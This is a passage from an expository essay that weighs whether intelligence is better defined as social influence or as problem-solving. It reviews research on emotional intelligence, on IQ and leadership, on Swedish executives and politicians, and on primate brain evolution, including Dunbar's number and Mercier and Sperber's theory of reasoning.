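The idea returned in the 1990s as emotional intelligence. Popular books used the term for almost every admirable trait, but some psychologists used it for an ability they could test with right and wrong answers. Their tests cover recognising emotions in faces, understanding how one emotion leads to another, and managing emotions. In a typical question on managing emotions, the test-taker reads about a colleague who has just lost a promotion and rates how well each of several responses would work.

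In 2014, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues examined whether emotional intelligence belongs among the broad abilities of CHC theory. They gave 688 college students tests of emotion perception, understanding and management, along with fifteen tests of five established broad abilities. A model that included emotional intelligence as another broad ability fitted the scores adequately. Emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.80 on the general factor, g, which means that g accounted for 64% of its variance after removing measurement error. Later versions of CHC theory list emotional intelligence as a tentative broad ability.

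This largely supports Wechsler on social understanding, but it is much less informative about influence. The management questions come closest to testing influence, but test-takers only write down what ought to work, without managing anyone. The answer key also comes from experts or from what most people say, so the approved answers tend to be kind, and someone who saw exactly how to make the disappointed colleague resign would get no credit for it.

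### What other people mean by intelligence

The ordinary meaning of "intelligence" deserves some weight here. Chen, following Carnap, holds that a scientific definition should cover most of what people already use the word for, but may depart from ordinary usage when that helps science. For example, zoologists had good reason to stop calling whales fish.

In 1981 Robert Sternberg and colleagues studied what Americans meant by intelligence. They asked people at a railway station, in a supermarket and in a college library to list behaviours typical of intelligent and unintelligent people, then had others rate how characteristic each behaviour was. Laypeople's ratings fell into three groups: practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. Ratings by psychologists who studied intelligence fell into similar groups, but with practical intelligence in place of social competence.

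So the public's concept of intelligence is more social than the experts', which counts against a pure problem-solving definition. But it doesn't match the influence definition either, because the behaviours that made up social competence included accepting others for what they are, admitting mistakes, being on time for appointments and having a social conscience. These describe a considerate person, and a demagogue may influence many people without doing any of them.

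Elena Grigorenko and colleagues found something similar in 2001 among the Luo, a people of western Kenya. Villagers used four main terms for intelligence: *rieko* (knowledge and skill, including what children learn at school), *luoro* (respect and consideration for others), *winjo* (comprehension) and *paro* (practical thinking). Only *rieko* was related to children's scores on Western-style tests. A Luo parent who praised a child's intelligence might mean several qualities that the tests didn't measure, but *luoro* is closer to obedience than to getting one's way. Neither study suggests that people ordinarily count the power to manipulate as intelligence, so adopting the influence definition because manipulation is dangerous changes the meaning of the word.

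### Do high scorers become leaders?

Few researchers have directly compared persuasiveness with IQ in large samples, but many have studied leadership. Leadership is a reasonable stand-in for influence because leaders get other people to do things, though it also includes planning and making decisions.

In *Intelligence and leadership* (2004), Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined the results of 151 independent samples from 96 sources. They estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at 0.21, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of intelligence in many of the samples. The correlation was higher when intelligence was measured by other people's impressions than by written tests, so part of the apparent connection reflects a reputation for intelligence. This may be because seeming clever helps a person to lead, or because people assume that their leaders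 are clever.

The figure also depends on how success is measured. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) quotes a correlation of only 0.17 from the same analysis for studies that compared test scores with how effective others thought the leader was.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means

If the correlation were 0.3, a round number slightly above the highest of these estimates, differences in intelligence would account for 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the differences in leadership. This percentage is easy to misread as negligible, so examples are more helpful.

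If both abilities follow a bell curve, people with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above average, will on average be 0.3 standard deviations above average as leaders. That level of leadership is higher than about 62 per cent of people's. In a randomly chosen pair, the person with the higher IQ will be the better leader about 60 per cent of the time. Choosing managers by IQ would therefore benefit an employer very little for a single hire, but noticeably over thousands.

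Given the same correlation, the best leader in every thousand would have an average IQ of only about 115. Roughly one person in six scores higher than that, so most very clever people would be led by people less clever than themselves, even though intelligence helps. Patel remarks that physicists are not running the world. This is what we should expect if intelligence contributes modestly to power, so it doesn't show that intelligence contributes nothing.

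The correlation also doesn't show what would happen if someone became more intelligent, because children from educated families may get both higher scores and better connections. It doesn't show whether the relationship is equally strong at all levels of ability, either.

Researchers also usually study people who already hold office, and how those people got their positions changes the correlation. If firms mostly promote people with above-average scores, managers will differ less in intelligence than the public does, which lowers the correlation among them. Suppose the true correlation is 0.27 and the spread of scores among managers is three quarters of the normal spread. A study of managers alone would then find a correlation of about 0.21. That drop matches the difference between the two estimates of Judge and colleagues.

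Selection can also make intelligence and charm appear negatively related when they are unrelated in the population. If a firm promotes anyone whose combined score for the two is high enough, less intelligent people need more charm to be promoted. Among the managers, the more intelligent will therefore tend to be less charming. Someone who studied only these managers might conclude that intelligence damages social skills, when the promotion rule had produced the whole effect.

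### Can a leader be too clever?

Antonakis and two colleagues tested the idea that leaders become less influential when they are much more intelligent than the people they lead. One of those colleagues, Dean Keith Simonton, had proposed the theory in a 1985 paper. Simonton assumed that people can follow someone up to about one standard deviation more intelligent than they are, and that anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. Under these assumptions, leaders are most influential at the level of intelligence where the number of people who can understand them most exceeds the number of potential critics.

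In a group with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 16, about 38 per cent of members are less intelligent than a leader with an IQ of 108 but close enough to him to follow what he says. Another 31 per cent are more intelligent than he is, which leaves a surplus of 7 percentage points. For a leader with an IQ of 119, the figures are about 31 and 12 per cent, a surplus of 19 points. At 132, hardly anyone is more intelligent than the leader, but only about 14 per cent of the group are both less intelligent and close enough to follow him, so the surplus falls to 11 points. The surplus is largest when the leader's IQ is 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. This peak should be lower in groups that care more about morale than about tasks, and higher in groups that care more about tasks.

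To test this, Antonakis and colleagues recruited 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, but obtained intelligence scores for only 171 of them, using a twelve-minute test. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses, about eight per manager, rated how often each manager behaved in ways typical of good leaders, such as inspiring people or setting out a strategy. Since office workers score about 106 on average, the theory predicted that ratings would peak at a score near 124.

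Managers' ratings for good leadership rose with intelligence, levelled off at an IQ of about 120 and then fell. One standard deviation more intelligence went with ratings 0.55 standard deviations higher at an IQ of 106, but 0.37 standard deviations lower at 128. The curve was statistically significant for eight of the ten good leadership styles, although one of the eight was significant only by a lenient test. Contrary to a second prediction, the most intelligent managers were not rated higher on the bad styles, such as avoiding decisions.

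The evidence that leadership ratings rise with IQ is stronger than the evidence that they fall at high IQs. The managers' average IQ was about 111, and if their scores followed a bell curve, only about ten of the 171 scored above 128. Antonakis and colleagues fitted a parabola, and a parabola that levels off must eventually turn down, so its shape at high IQs depends partly on the many managers with middling scores. The sample also includes only people who had been promoted. If very clever people can become managers with less charm than others need, that alone would lead their staff to rate them lower. Antonakis and colleagues controlled for personality, which probably removes some but not all of this effect.

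Antonakis and colleagues also measured how leaders seem to others, which can differ from how well they perform. They mention research in which more brilliant American presidents performed better in office but had won election by narrower margins. They quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's cynical summary that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". This matters a good deal for the influence definition, because winning over the crowd is the ability in question.

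The theory assumes that clever leaders don't simplify what they say, because simplifying may sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. The penalty for being too clever therefore depends on leaders being unable to adjust their language to each listener. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if a leader could do this, intelligence would simply help her, with diminishing returns.

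### Swedish chief executives and politicians

Sweden has much better data on who reaches high positions. Until recently, nearly every Swedish man took two days of military tests at 18, before he had a career that could affect the results. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the scores of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with company records. About 26,000 of the men ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

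The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and gave him a score for what Adams and colleagues call noncognitive ability. Men scored higher if they seemed outgoing, persistent, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility. The table shows how many standard deviations the average man in each of several groups scored above the average for all men, calculated from the averages Adams and colleagues report.

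| Group | Cognitive ability | Noncognitive ability | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, small companies | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Chief executives, large companies | 1.04 | 1.30 | 0.67 |
| Heirs running family firms | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Physicians | 1.21 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Engineers | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The men who ran companies with assets of more than about 1.3 billion dollars had an average score equivalent to an IQ of about 116. Physicians scored higher, and engineers scored about the same. The interview score set the executives apart. When Adams and colleagues calculated how well each trait predicted becoming a chief executive, noncognitive ability received 58 per cent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. One centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points. Patel had suspected that abstract reasoning would matter less than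 height, but for these men at least it mattered more.

Only 148 of the men ran large companies, about one in 8,600. If they were the top scorers on a single scale of leadership ability, their average intelligence score would imply a correlation of about 0.27 between that scale and intelligence. This is a crude check, because nobody gets such a job on ability alone, but it suggests that the modest correlations found in small studies of leadership are roughly right.

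The interview score is the closest thing in these data to a measure of social ability, but it is only a rough one, because it depends on stability and initiative as much as on skill with people. Still, a man gets a high score by making a good impression on a stranger in conversation, which is a small act of influence. That may be one reason the score predicts who will later impress a board of directors.

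Even together, the three traits leave most of the outcome unexplained. The median large-company executive was in the top 5 per cent for the combination, but more than 60,000 men scored higher. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient. Good scores also explain only about a tenth of the extra pay of large-company executives, and even less of how their firms are run or how well the firms perform.

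Some of those 60,000 men presumably never wanted the job. Knüpfer and his colleagues told Science Norway, a research news site, that many of the cleverest people may think the pressure and uncertainty aren't worth the money. This is again a matter of inclination rather than ability, and it would lower the correlation between intelligence and power without making intelligent people any less capable of gaining power. But it can't be the whole explanation, because about 18,000 of the men who scored better than the median large-company executive had gone into corporate management. Many of them probably wanted the top job, and fewer than one in a hundred could have it. Luck, connections and skills that the army didn't test probably determined who got it. The heirs in the table were not much above average on anything, which shows how far position can substitute for ability.

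Politics might seem a better test than business, because politicians have to win people over in public. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and colleagues, used the same military scores to study all of Sweden's municipal politicians and members of parliament. On average, politicians scored higher than the people they represented on both the intelligence test and the interview. The advantage persisted when they were compared with their own brothers, so coming from a privileged family does not fully explain it.

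Sweden may be unusual, though, because its parties draw up lists of candidates, and a candidate's place on the list largely determines whether they are elected. The scores therefore reflect who wins over party colleagues at least as much as who wins over voters. The balance between the two scores could be quite different in a country where candidates appeal directly to the public.

### People who make their teams better

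All these studies look back at the scores of people who already hold a position. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) instead randomly assigned people to groups and measured each person's effect on the group.

The researchers first tested people individually on memory, pattern puzzles and a task of finding the highest value of an unknown function. They then randomly assigned people to teams of three, which did similar tasks together. Each person worked in up to four teams. The researchers used the individual scores to predict how well each team would do. If a person's teams kept beating their predictions, whoever the teammates were, that person was probably the reason. A chess grandmaster would improve any chess team, but would be a "team player" in this sense only if the team did better than his own skill could explain.

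The final sample was 255 people. Someone one standard deviation above average as a team player raised a team's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65 per cent of the effect of being equally far above average at the task. IQ did not predict who was a good team player, and neither did personality, education or gender. Scores on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test did. In this test, people look at photographs cropped to show only the eyes and choose which of four words describes the emotion. Participants could look up the words, which partly answers the old objection that tests of social intelligence are really tests of vocabulary.

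Weidmann and Deming combined the eyes test and the team-player effect into a single measure of social skill, and found that social skill improved team performance about as much as IQ did. This is better evidence for a separate social ability than any questionnaire, because it comes from effects on other people. It is less clear how team players had this effect, but they may have made others try harder, since their teams were more likely to keep working until the time ran out and the effect appeared even in tasks where members worked separately. Team players were no more likely than anyone else to be chosen as the team's reporter, the person who entered its answers. If that is typical, groups don't easily recognise the people who improve them, and such people may not be the ones who rise to high office.

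Intelligence did matter in a later experiment, which tested leaders instead of ordinary members. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, randomly assigned 249 leaders to six teams each. Every team had to solve puzzles, such as finding out why a machine had broken down, using clues divided among the leader and three followers. The leader had to get the followers' clues and decide on the answer. Leaders whose skill was one standard deviation above average solved 53 per cent of the problems, compared with 10 per cent for those one standard deviation below.

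Scores on a test of emotional perceptiveness correlated 0.45 with a leader's results, and reasoning ability was also among the strongest predictors. This need not conflict with the earlier experiment, because a leader who has to combine the clues is solving a puzzle while running a conversation, which takes both abilities. Perceptiveness still predicted success when Weidmann and colleagues controlled for how well each leader solved such puzzles alone, though its correlation with results fell to 0.26. Good leaders asked more questions than bad ones, and their teams took more turns in conversation, but the leaders themselves did not talk more.

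In the same experiment, people who overestimated their own performance were more eager to lead, with a correlation of 0.27, while those who judged themselves accurately tended to contribute more to their teams. Both correlations are small, but if they hold outside the laboratory, the people who seek office are not quite the best choices for the group, and a study limited to people in office will underestimate how much ability matters.

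Weidmann and colleagues had the same leaders direct teams of AI agents on equivalent puzzles. After correction for measurement error, leaders' results with the agents correlated 0.81 with their results with humans. This method could help address Edward Thorndike's doubt that social intelligence could ever be tested in a laboratory, since AI followers cost little and can behave the same way for every leader. However, leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with human teams but not with AI teams, so the test would underrate someone whose main strength is warmth. The followers, human and AI, also had no reason to resist, because they shared the leader's goal of solving the puzzle, whereas a negotiator or a candidate for office has to deal with people who would prefer a different result.

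## Did primate intelligence evolve for social life or for finding food?

Monkeys and apes compete with the animals they live among for fruit, mates and safe places to sleep. Some biologists think living this way made them clever. If so, the ability to solve problems may have started as a by-product of dealing with others, which seems to support defining intelligence as social influence. The main alternative is that they became clever by foraging, because the best food is often hard to find and open.

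### The social intelligence hypothesis

The primatologist Alison Jolly proposed an early version of the hypothesis after watching lemurs in Madagascar. Lemurs live in groups much like those of monkeys but are far worse at handling unfamiliar objects. In *Lemur Social Behavior and Primate Intelligence* (1966), Jolly reasoned that primates could evidently have a complex society without being clever with objects, but that this cleverness had appeared only in primates that lived in groups. Social life therefore probably came first and shaped the intelligence that followed. But the lemurs show that group living isn't enough to produce this cleverness, so lemurs and monkeys must have differed in some other way.

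The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey reached a similar view ten years later in *The social function of intellect* (1976), which credits Jolly in a postscript. Apes reason impressively in laboratories, but Humphrey knew of no wild ape that had used its full reasoning powers on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees learn to fish for termites with sticks by trial and error or by copying. A researcher who tried it himself found no way to work out in advance which stick to use or where to push it in, and did best by imitating an experienced chimpanzee. Since natural selection rarely maintains burdensome abilities that animals don't need, Humphrey asked what purpose the apes' intelligence served.

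Humphrey's answer was other animals. He suggested that Robinson Crusoe's life became intellectually difficult when Man Friday arrived. A social animal has to predict how others will respond to its actions, using ambiguous evidence that keeps changing, partly because of those actions. Humphrey compared this to chess. He also thought that selection for intelligence would reinforce itself. If animals that outwit their rivals leave more offspring, the next generation will face cleverer rivals, while nuts will be no harder to crack. The main limit would be time, since an animal that socialises all morning has to find food twice as efficiently in the afternoon.

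Much of this argument depends on the claim that apes find food easily, but there is little evidence for that. Humphrey himself added that the gorillas' food was easy to harvest "provided they knew where to find it". An expert forager may look idle because it has already learned where the food is.

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected the case that primate intelligence evolved for social scheming in a 1988 book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*. They were especially interested in deception. In one of their examples, a young baboon called Paul came across an adult female who had just dug up a root. Paul looked around and screamed. His mother, who outranked the other female, chased her away, and Paul ate the root. Alliances were the other main kind of evidence. Frans de Waal had watched an old male chimpanzee at a Dutch zoo lose the top position to a rival and then help a younger male overthrow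 that rival. The old male got more chances to mate under the new leader than he had under the rival.

Paul influenced his mother, but it is less clear that he understood her. He may have learned that screaming near an adult with food tends to get him food, without thinking about what his mother would believe. Moore and colleagues raised the same doubt about children who pass false-belief tests.

### Outwitting others or learning from them

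The social intelligence hypothesis comes in several versions, and not all of them support the influence definition. In the Machiavellian version, other animals are mainly rivals to outmanoeuvre, while in the cultural version they are mainly partners and teachers. Humphrey's paper contains both ideas. It describes animals exploiting one another, but it also calls society a "polytechnic school" where the young learn practical skills, and suggests that the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together.

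Later writers developed the cultural version further. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues modelled how brains could expand because they let animals store and manage useful information, much of it learned from others. Tomasello and Moll argued in a 2010 book chapter that human sophistication comes less from greater individual brainpower than from a unique ability to combine it with that of others. On this account, one of the most valuable social skills is choosing whom to learn from, which is closer to being influenced well than to influencing others. Although teaching is a form of influence, learning well doesn't require being persuasive.

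*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes an experiment that tested the two versions against each other. Children aged three to seven watched an unfamiliar sticker-sharing game and then played it themselves. They could use what they had seen to get more stickers from their partner, or they could copy it. They mostly copied, even after four rounds and even when copying earned them fewer stickers. Children who were better at understanding other minds copied more selectively but were no better at exploiting their partners. This favours the cultural version, although the prize was small and young children may become more strategic later.

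Orangutans also provide some evidence. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared two closely related species in zoos, where their surroundings were similar. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones and were more cautious and patient. The cultural version predicts this difference, because a species with more chances to learn from others should gain more from being able to learn. But the two species differ in many other ways, and a comparison of only two can't rule those out as the cause.

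Researchers who favor the social explanation disagree about the role of culture. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, object that living in groups is very hard on primates, so they would be unlikely to do it just to exchange information. They also cite a study of yearling baboons in which a female's foraging skill at weaning predicted her lifetime reproductive success. This suggests that she had acquired the important skills before the years when she would learn most from the group.

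### Dunbar's regression

In 1992 Robin Dunbar turned the social hypothesis into something that researchers could test with numbers. He used the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer, important for learning and processing information) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Across primates, a higher ratio went with larger groups. The percentage of fruit in the diet showed no such relationship. With N for the average group size and C for the neocortex ratio, the line that best fitted the data was

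log₁₀ N = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀ C

Without the logarithms, N is about 1.24 × C^3.389, so doubling the ratio multiplies the predicted group size by more than ten. Chimpanzees have a ratio of about 3.2, for which the equation predicts a group of about 65. Their average in Dunbar's data was about 54. The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives 148. Rounded to 150, this became known as Dunbar's number, the supposed limit on how many stable relationships a person can maintain.

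The human ratio is higher than that of any other primate, so predicting a group size of 150 means extending the regression line beyond the data. The equation is also so steep that a 5 per cent error in the ratio changes the predicted group size by about 18 per cent. *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed* (Lindenfors et al., 2021) repeated the calculation with different data and statistical methods. One family of methods gave averages between 69 and 109, with 95 per cent intervals running from 4 to 520. Another gave averages between 16 and 42, with intervals running from 2 to 336. These intervals are too wide for the regression to establish any particular limit on human groups.

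Dunbar's other evidence for the number comes from counting people's contacts. His 2020 review, *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, lists averages from 78 to 250, with an overall mean of about 154. Christmas card lists averaged 153.5 people, and email networks 250. These figures suggest that many people have one or two hundred contacts, but they don't show that the neocortex sets the limit. Lack of time could produce a similar number, and some counts, such as wedding guest lists, depend partly on the size of the venue.

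Lindenfors and colleagues note that several studies have replicated the correlation among other primates, some only for females, while others found no significant relationship. Most of these studies used the same brain measurements, so their results are not fully independent.

### Fruit, leaves and group size

The most prominent challenge to the social explanation is *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017), which compared more than 140 primate species, over three times as many as earlier studies. It adjusted for body size, because large animals tend to have large brains, and for ancestry, because related species inherit many of the same traits. If ten monkey species inherited both large brains and a tendency to live in large groups from one ancestor, they are closer to one piece of evidence than ten.

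After these adjustments, fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Species that also ate animal protein did too, though the difference was smaller. Group size, mating system and social system did not predict brain size. DeCasien and colleagues suggest that fruit is more demanding because it is scattered in space and time and often has to be extracted from a protective skin.

According to *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien had started with a different problem. One earlier study had found the largest brains in monogamous species, and another had found them in species whose groups contain several males and several females. Both had presented their results as support for Dunbar's social brain hypothesis. Unless researchers decide in advance which societies are the most complex, almost any result can fit the hypothesis.

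*Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (Powell, Isler and Barton, 2017) also found that brain size was associated with diet, home range size and whether an animal was active by day or night, but found little evidence for an effect of group size. The results changed from one dataset to another even when the species and explanatory variables were the same, which made the researchers doubt that such correlations could show what brains had evolved to do.

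Shultz and Dunbar (2022) replied that the two sides were measuring different things. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social variables were consistently associated with the size of the neocortex and of the whole brain, while diet was associated with brain size relative to body size. This is a fair but partial reply to anyone who uses relative brain size to test a hypothesis about the neocortex. The neocortex makes up most of the brain in monkeys and apes, so an effect on it should usually be visible in the size of the whole brain.

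Dunbar has since given diet a larger role. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), he proposes that some primates came to rely on large groups rather than large bodies for protection from predators, and that their brains grew as a result, though substantial growth was possible only in species that moved to a diet with more fruit. If he is right, fruit made larger brains possible but wasn't the reason they evolved, so finding that diet predicts brain size best doesn't show that brains evolved for finding food.

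Even the link between eating fruit and having a larger brain may arise because eating leaves favours a smaller one. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud et al., 2022) found that brains became relatively larger when a lineage moved to a more complex society and relatively smaller when it moved towards eating leaves. Leaves take a lot of energy to digest, so leaf-eaters could have small brains because they have less energy to support them, rather than because leaves are easy to find.

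Other recent work also tends to find both influences. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers and colleagues (2021) found that diet appeared in all of their best-fitting models for primates, and that brain volume was also related to two measures of sociality. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) used scans from 16 species to study two regions at the front of the brain. Daily travel distance, a sign of how hard an animal has to work for food, and population density, a rough measure of social demands, both helped to explain the size of these regions. Population density mattered much more for the frontal pole, which is involved in judging one's own thoughts, than for the other region, which is used in working memory.

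None of these regressions is very reliable on its own. *Whatever you want* (2019) tried every combination of six commonly used explanatory variables and found that the apparent cause of brain growth depended on which ones the model included. Body size explains most of the variation, leaving little for the other variables to explain, and those variables are correlated with each other. Species that eat fruit, for example, may also live longer and range more widely. Food and social life probably both mattered, but comparisons of living species can't show how much each contributed.

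### A model of the human brain's energy budget

In their 2018 paper, *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to estimate the proportions for humans by another method. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so their model tracks how a female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body as she grows. A larger brain gives her more skill, which she uses to get more energy. She faces four kinds of challenge: getting food alone, getting it with partners, competing against another individual, and competing alongside her group against another group.

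González-Forero and Gardner varied the mix of challenges in their model and looked for one that produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies. The best match was 60 per cent ecological (getting food alone), 30 per cent cooperative and 10 per cent competition between groups. Competition between individuals, which is central to the Machiavellian version, appeared unimportant. More cooperation led to smaller brains, because partners could rely on each other's skills and save energy.

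These percentages describe the mix of challenges in the model, so they don't mean that 60 per cent of the brain is for finding food. A good match also doesn't prove that our ancestors faced this mix, since another model might fit just as well. Ecology alone doesn't explain why only humans ended up with such large brains, since other primates also have to find food. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made the difference by giving people more to learn, which made additional brain tissue worth the energy it uses. On this view, social life still played an important role, because people learned from one another rather than because they competed.

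*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) used a later version of the model to reproduce the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives). In this version, genes that led to larger brains also led to more egg-producing follicles late in development. Brains grew larger because selection favored the follicles, not because it acted directly on brain size. This genetic link arose only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and what looks like culture that accumulates over generations. If something like this happened, there may be no simple answer to what the large human brain evolved "for".

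### Children and apes take the same tests

Brain size is only an indirect guide to what an animal can do. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested abilities directly in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, giving 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward and choosing the right tool. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

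The children should have done better than the apes in both kinds of task if humans simply had more general intelligence, but mainly in the social tasks if humans had evolved special skills for learning from their culture. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
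| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well overall on the physical tasks, but the children did far better on the social ones. Of the four physical tasks that tested causality, chimpanzees did better on one, in which 74 per cent of them used a stick to reach a reward, compared with 23 per cent of children. The children did better on the other three. Herrmann and colleagues therefore consider another explanation, that humans are unusually good at understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

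Few of the social tasks tested influence. The closest was pointing at a cup to get the experimenter to hand over the reward inside, and all three species scored between 72 and 74 per cent. Children were better at choosing a gesture that suited what the experimenter could see, but their largest advantage by far was in copying. The experiment therefore supports the cultural version of the hypothesis much better than the Machiavellian one, because it suggests that small children are exceptionally good at learning from others but doesn't show that they are exceptionally good at manipulating them.

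The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies had found no significant effect of using a human partner instead of another ape, and that the children were shyer than the apes during testing. David Leavens and colleagues argue more broadly in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2017) that such comparisons confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing. The children had grown up in families where adults pointed things out to them every day, while the apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre. Experience could therefore explain some of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain all of a difference as large as 86 to 10.

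By adulthood, humans are better than chimpanzees at physical problems. Herrmann and colleagues think the early social skills explain this, because those skills let children learn language, numbers and techniques that others have already worked out. An adult who solves an equation alone, for example, is using methods that other people invented and taught. In their view, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

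Later researchers gave the same or similar tests to other animals and found that scores didn't consistently rise with brain size. In *The lemur baseline* (2020), three species of lemur scored lower than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks but about the same on the social ones. The three species didn't differ significantly from each other, although one was a mouse lemur, whose brain weighs less than two grams. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens, whose brains are far smaller than an ape's, performed much like apes in both areas.

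### One ability or several?

Primates may have one broad ability that they use both for finding food and for social life, although the debate over which came first in shaping intelligence assumes that each would have produced its own kind. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, looked for such an ability by searching more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food. They added published records of deception, and adjusted the counts because researchers report more of these behaviours in species that they study more.

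Across 62 species, all five measures rose together. A single component, similar in principle to the human general factor, accounted for 65 per cent of the variation. Tool use correlated most strongly with it (0.88) and deception least, though still strongly (0.74). Species that deceive each other more also tend to use more tools. The component also predicted how well species did in laboratory tests, and the pattern remained when Reader and colleagues left out the great apes.

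Group size, however, explained only about 4 per cent of the differences between species in this general ability, and it didn't predict laboratory performance. Reader and colleagues did find the usual correlation between group size and brain size. They note that group size is a crude measure of social complexity, since fifty animals that ignore each other may need less social skill than five that form alliances. But if social pressure did drive primate intelligence, it produced an ability that extends well beyond social life.

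These measures should be treated with some caution because they count behaviour that somebody happened to notice and publish. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchin monkeys accounted for 96 per cent of recorded tool use in an earlier collection of the same kind. Abilities can also rise together across species without depending on one underlying process. For example, a species with a long childhood might gain several separate abilities because it has time to develop them all.

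When Reader and colleagues controlled for ancestry, they still found a single component across the five measures, but deception was less closely related to it. In a wider analysis that included diet and group size, deception was also associated with larger groups on a second component. This could indicate a partly separate Machiavellian ability, but Reader and colleagues caution against giving the result much weight because the second component did not appear in their other analyses of the five measures.

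An experiment with lemurs gives clearer evidence of a specialised social skill. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 60 animals from six species. Duke University's *Social Animals Have More Social Smarts* describes the test, in which a lemur could steal food from a person who was facing the plate or from one who wasn't. Species that live in larger groups were more likely to steal from the person who wasn't facing the plate. They did no better than species from smaller groups in a test without a competitor.

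Studies of individuals within a species have also given mixed results. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) found that cotton-top tamarins that did well on one task tended to do well on others. But when Herrmann and colleagues analysed individual scores from the children and chimpanzees they had tested, in 2010, a single general factor didn't fit either species. The chimpanzees' scores formed one group for spatial tasks and another for everything else, while the children's formed separate spatial, physical and social groups. Reader and colleagues expect a mix, with some processes serving many purposes and others only a few.

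### Reasoning as a way to win arguments

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber extended the social explanation to reasoning, the ability that seems most typical of problem-solving. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they proposed that human reasoning evolved so that people could produce arguments to persuade others and evaluate the arguments others used on them. They defined reasoning narrowly, as finding and assessing reasons. Most everyday inference, such as seeing dark clouds and expecting rain, happens without it.

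They support the theory with evidence that people reason badly alone. In one puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The correct choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose E alone or E and 4. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, only 9 per cent of students working alone got it right, compared with 75 per cent of groups.

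Mercier and Sperber attribute the difference to how people look for reasons. A person alone mostly finds reasons for what she already believes. This seriously hinders the search for truth but helps an advocate, who needs arguments for one side. In a group, other people supply the criticism. Mercier and colleagues later asked people to justify their answers to logic problems and then to assess other people's justifications, one of which was secretly their own. Of those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument.

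The psychologist Jonathan Evans objected that reasoning is for thinking as well as for arguing. People use it to imagine the consequences of different actions, and a hunter who works out from a few tracks where a wounded antelope has gone may find food without persuading anyone. People's preference for their own side could also be a by-product of memory, since a belief tends to bring to mind the facts that led to it. Mercier and Sperber's evidence shows that reasoning works better in discussion, but many abilities work better in conditions other than those in which they evolved.

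Their theory also depends on listeners being able to tell good arguments from bad ones. If listeners accepted anything, a speaker could persuade them as easily with flattery or shouting as with good reasoning. So even if people learned to reason in order to influence others, reasoning could influence them only because they had some ability to judge whether an argument was correct.

### From origins to definitions

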